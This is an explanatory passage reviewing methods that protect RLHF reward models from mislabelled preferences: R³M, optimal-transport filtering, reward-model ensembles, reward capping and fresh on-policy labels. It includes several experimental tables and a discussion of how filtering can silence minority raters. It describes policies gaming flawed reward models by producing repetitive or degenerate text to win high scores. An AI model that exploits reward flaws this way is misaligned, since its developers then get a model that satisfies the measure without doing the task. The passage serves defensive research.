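Suppose λ is 0.1, so that ln(1/λ − 1) is 2.2. If the reward model scores explanations 3 units above repetitive text and a rater picks the repetitive text by mistake, Δ is −3 and the correction is 5.2. The wrong label then has a weight of 0.1 in the next update, compared with 0.95 in ordinary training. About two correct labels can balance it, compared with twenty in ordinary training.

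A misclick with no competing labels is not treated this way. Its reward gap grows to 2.2, where the correction falls to zero, and then keeps growing as it would in ordinary training.

The paper proves that the squared error of the learned rewards is at most proportional to (s + m)/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels, m the number of possible prompt–response combinations and n the number of labels. This bound can shrink to zero only if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, if errors grew with the square root of the dataset's size, 10,000 labels would contain 100 errors and a million would contain 1,000. Raters who misclick 1% of the time would break this condition because their errors would grow in proportion to the dataset, reaching 10,000 in a million labels.

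The theorem is also weaker support for R³M than it seems. At the value of λ used in the proof, the penalty on a correction always exceeds the benefit, so every δ is zero and the method is the same as ordinary training. The theorem shows that a few scattered errors do limited harm on average, whether or not a developer uses R³M. Its measure of error also gives little weight to rarely compared responses, where a single misclick matters most.

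The robot experiments are more informative. One of their three types of artificial noise reversed the labels on the pairs with the largest true differences in reward, which is the kind of error a misclick in favour of a degenerate response causes. The table gives each policy's score as a share of the score from training on the true reward, first for ordinary training and then for R³M.

| Simulated robot | 6.25% reversed | 12.5% reversed | 25% reversed |
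|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 → 0.90 | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.09 → 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.88 → 0.92 | 0.75 → 0.82 | 0.21 → 0.26 |
| Hopper | 0.19 → 0.29 | 0.15 → 0.19 | 0.08 → 0.16 |

R³M helped in all but one case, but the results varied a lot between runs, and neither method worked well when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Wu found that reversing the labels on the clearest 30% of pairs left a language reward model's signal largely intact. The robot results suggest that label errors can harm a policy much more than a reward model, though the robot and language tasks are very different.

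The language experiments used the original human labels and a version of R³M for DPO. Claude 3 Sonnet compared each trained model with its starting point on 800 prompts. R³M raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries. The sampling error on each difference is about 2.5 points, so the gains are plausible but not large. Another method, which trains once, discards the pairs with small learned gaps and trains again, did slightly better on summaries but took twice as much computation.

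R³M corrected 1.2% of the labels in the dialogue data, which came from HH-RLHF. The vote of ten reward models had cast doubt on about 25% of that dataset and Cleanlab had flagged 39%, so the three methods measure different things.

### Leaving labels out by optimal transport

The method that Pan and colleagues published in 2026 compares each label with the scores of similar responses. It converts every response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts lie close together. The cost of matching label i with the predicted score for response j is

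(distance between the two embeddings)² + (loss between the label and the predicted score).

An optimal-transport algorithm then matches labels with predictions to make the total mismatch as small as possible, but it only has to match a fraction κ of them. With κ = 0.8, it can leave out the 20% that match worst, and the reward model trains on the rest. If a looping response has the top score but the model gives similar looping responses low scores, that response's label matches poorly and is probably left out. The algorithm repeats the matching after each update, so a label left out at one step can return later.

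Pan and colleagues flipped labels artificially in three datasets of individual scores, and kept the test labels unchanged.

| Dataset | Error with ordinary training | Best competing method | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

The figures are mean squared errors, so lower is better. The method clearly improved on ordinary training, but its lead over the best competitor was small. The researchers also used the reward models to train two language models and had DeepSeek-V3 score the safety of their answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores on three tests rose from 0.727 to 0.745, from 0.217 to 0.268 and from 0.658 to 0.684. Llama 2 7B started higher and gained between 0.012 and 0.036.

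The best κ was close to the share of correct labels, which developers don't know when the errors occur naturally. The method also takes more computing power than ordinary training, and it works on scores for single responses, so developers would have to adapt it for comparisons between two responses. Pan and colleagues add that it may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern. If a truncated display has led raters to praise every response that loops near the end, the wrong labels are consistent with one another and easy for the model to fit.

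Methods that look for conflict between labels can easily miss a rating error on a response unlike any other in the dataset, because its only label has no others to conflict with.

### Using several reward models at once

A developer can also leave the labels alone and score the policy's responses with several reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty of λ times the variance.

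Suppose four models give a repeated word a score of 0 and the fifth gives it 5, while all five give a good answer 0.8. The repeated word wins on mean score, 1 to 0.8. The good answer wins under both of the more cautious rules. Its lowest score is 0.8, compared with 0 for the repeated word. With λ = 0.5, its penalised score is also 0.8, while the repeated word's variance of 4 lowers its penalised score to 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.

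The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and most of the reward models had 44 million. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, supplied the labels and judged the results. In half the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

With best-of-n sampling and n as high as 12,500, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when labels were flipped. The paper reports that the ensembles raised the final score by up to about 30% without flipped labels and 75% with them, although its abstract gives 70%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the reward's zero point is set by convention. The share of prompts on which the ensemble's answer beat a single reward model's is a clearer measure.

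| Rule | Best-of-n, no flips | Best-of-n, 25% flipped | PPO, no flips | PPO, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 54.9% | 57.8% | 58.1% | 60.2% |
| Lowest score | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| Mean minus variance penalty | 57.2% | 58.2% | 60.2% | 63.0% |

Ensembles of reward models helped in every case, and their advantage was only slightly larger with flipped labels. Most of the benefit therefore came from correcting faults that reward models have even when every label is right.

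With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss in quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the final policy significantly worse. The ensemble requires training and running five reward models, though four did about as well.

Some of the published samples are close to degenerate. Asked for the nearest airport to Seattle, a PPO policy trained on one reward model wrote a long paragraph that repeatedly called the airport a major hub. Coste and colleagues think the reward model had learned to score longer answers higher regardless of content. The samples come from the main experiments, some of which had no flipped labels, so they don't show that rating errors were responsible. The ensembles' answers were less repetitive but still flawed. One placed the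 airport 70 miles east of the city, and another said four times that users of cloud computing could reach their data "quickly and easily".

An ensemble is a weaker defence against an isolated misclick than these results might suggest, because all five models trained on the same labels, including the mistaken one. If they all learned the mistake, even their lowest score would be too high. Training each model on a different fifth of the data would confine the misclick to one model, and taking the lowest score would then remove its effect. Coste and colleagues trained each model on all the data because reward models trained on less performed worse.

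### Capping the reward

Capping reward scores limits how far a wrong label can put a response ahead. Cheng and colleagues build a cap into the reward model with the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If a good answer has a raw score of 3 and a misrated one has a raw score of 10, tanh turns these into 0.995 and almost exactly 1, so the misrated answer's lead shrinks from 7 to 0.005. At β = 0.1, this lead raises the misrated answer's odds relative to the good one by 5%, where the uncapped lead would raise them by a factor of e^70.

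Capping rewards works only if good answers also score near the maximum. If a good answer has a raw score of 0.5, tanh reduces it to 0.46. A misrated response at the cap then scores 0.54 higher, which multiplies its odds by more than 200. The cap also hides differences between good and excellent answers, so the policy has less to learn from at the top of the scale.

*RIME* caps the reward for each step of a robot's movement, but the rewards add up, so a long sequence can still build up a large lead. The paper includes the cap as a standard part of the design and doesn't test it as a defence against wrong labels.

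### Fresh labels on the policy's own responses

New comparisons of the policy's latest output are especially useful against degenerate responses, because raters then see the responses that training has made more common. Suppose one in a million of the base model's responses is a certain kind of looping text. A developer would need to compare about 500,000 pairs of those responses to expect to see it once. If a misclick then leads training to raise the looping text to 10% of the output, about 180 of the next 1,000 comparisons will pair it with something else.

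Raters who err 1% of the time will reject the looping text in about 178 of those comparisons and choose it in two. With the original misclick, that makes three labels for it and 178 against. If the other responses were all equally good, the reward model would learn to score the looping text about 4 units below them. The correct labels outweigh the first error even though nobody has found or removed it.

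Fresh labels correct an error only if the new raters can see what the old ones missed. If a truncated display makes 90% of raters prefer the looping text, the same 180 comparisons produce 162 labels in its favour. The looping text ends up 2.2 units ahead, with far more evidence for that lead than one misclick could supply. A software fault that reverses labels would have the same effect.

Ibarz and colleagues found that continued labelling during training made score collapses in Atari games temporary. Labelling throughout training costs money, and the policy may produce bad text for a while before the new labels arrive. Raters may also reject "blue blue blue" and soon after see "sky sky sky", so the process will end quickly only if the reward model generalises from one repeated word to others.

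New labels help little with a response that still appears only once in a million samples, but a response that rare also does little harm. Coste and colleagues collected all their labels before training, and they leave open whether ensembles would help as much if the reward models were retrained on new labels.

### Filters and minority judgements

Most of these safeguards rely on agreement between raters, so they can remove sound but unusual judgements. Even a simple majority vote exaggerates the common view. Suppose 70% of careful raters prefer a detailed answer and 30% a short one. With single labels, a reward model learns a reward gap of about 0.85 in favour of the detailed answer. If it trains on majority votes of three raters, the short answer wins 22% of the time and the gap grows to 1.3. With fifteen raters per vote, the short answer wins 5% of the time and the gap is 2.9.

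Flipping labels goes further, because it records a person as saying the opposite of what they meant. The harm can also fall mainly on one group. If one rater in ten recognises an insult that the others miss, a vote of reward models trained mostly on the others' labels will tend to mark that rater's label as wrong every time. The optimal-transport method would tend to drop the same labels, since they contradict the scores of similar responses.

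Correcting labels can erase genuine disagreement between raters when both responses are ordinary, but this is much less of a concern when one is degenerate. No careful reader prefers a response that repeats "blue" two hundred times, so correcting a label that favors it doesn't override a real preference. Simple checks for repetition can often detect such responses. Developers can therefore filter labels strictly when one response is plainly worthless and leave disputed labels on ordinary pairs as they are.

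Checking raters by repeating questions is fairer than comparing them with the majority, because it only requires them to agree with themselves. But it is not neutral, since removing inconsistent annotators shifted many majority judgements in the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied.

A more cautious approach is to use the automatic methods only to choose which labels to check, then send those response pairs back to the original raters with their earlier answers hidden. If a method flags 5% of 100,000 labels, raters would have 5,000 comparisons to repeat. Those who misclicked would usually correct the mistake, and those who intended their first answer could give it again.
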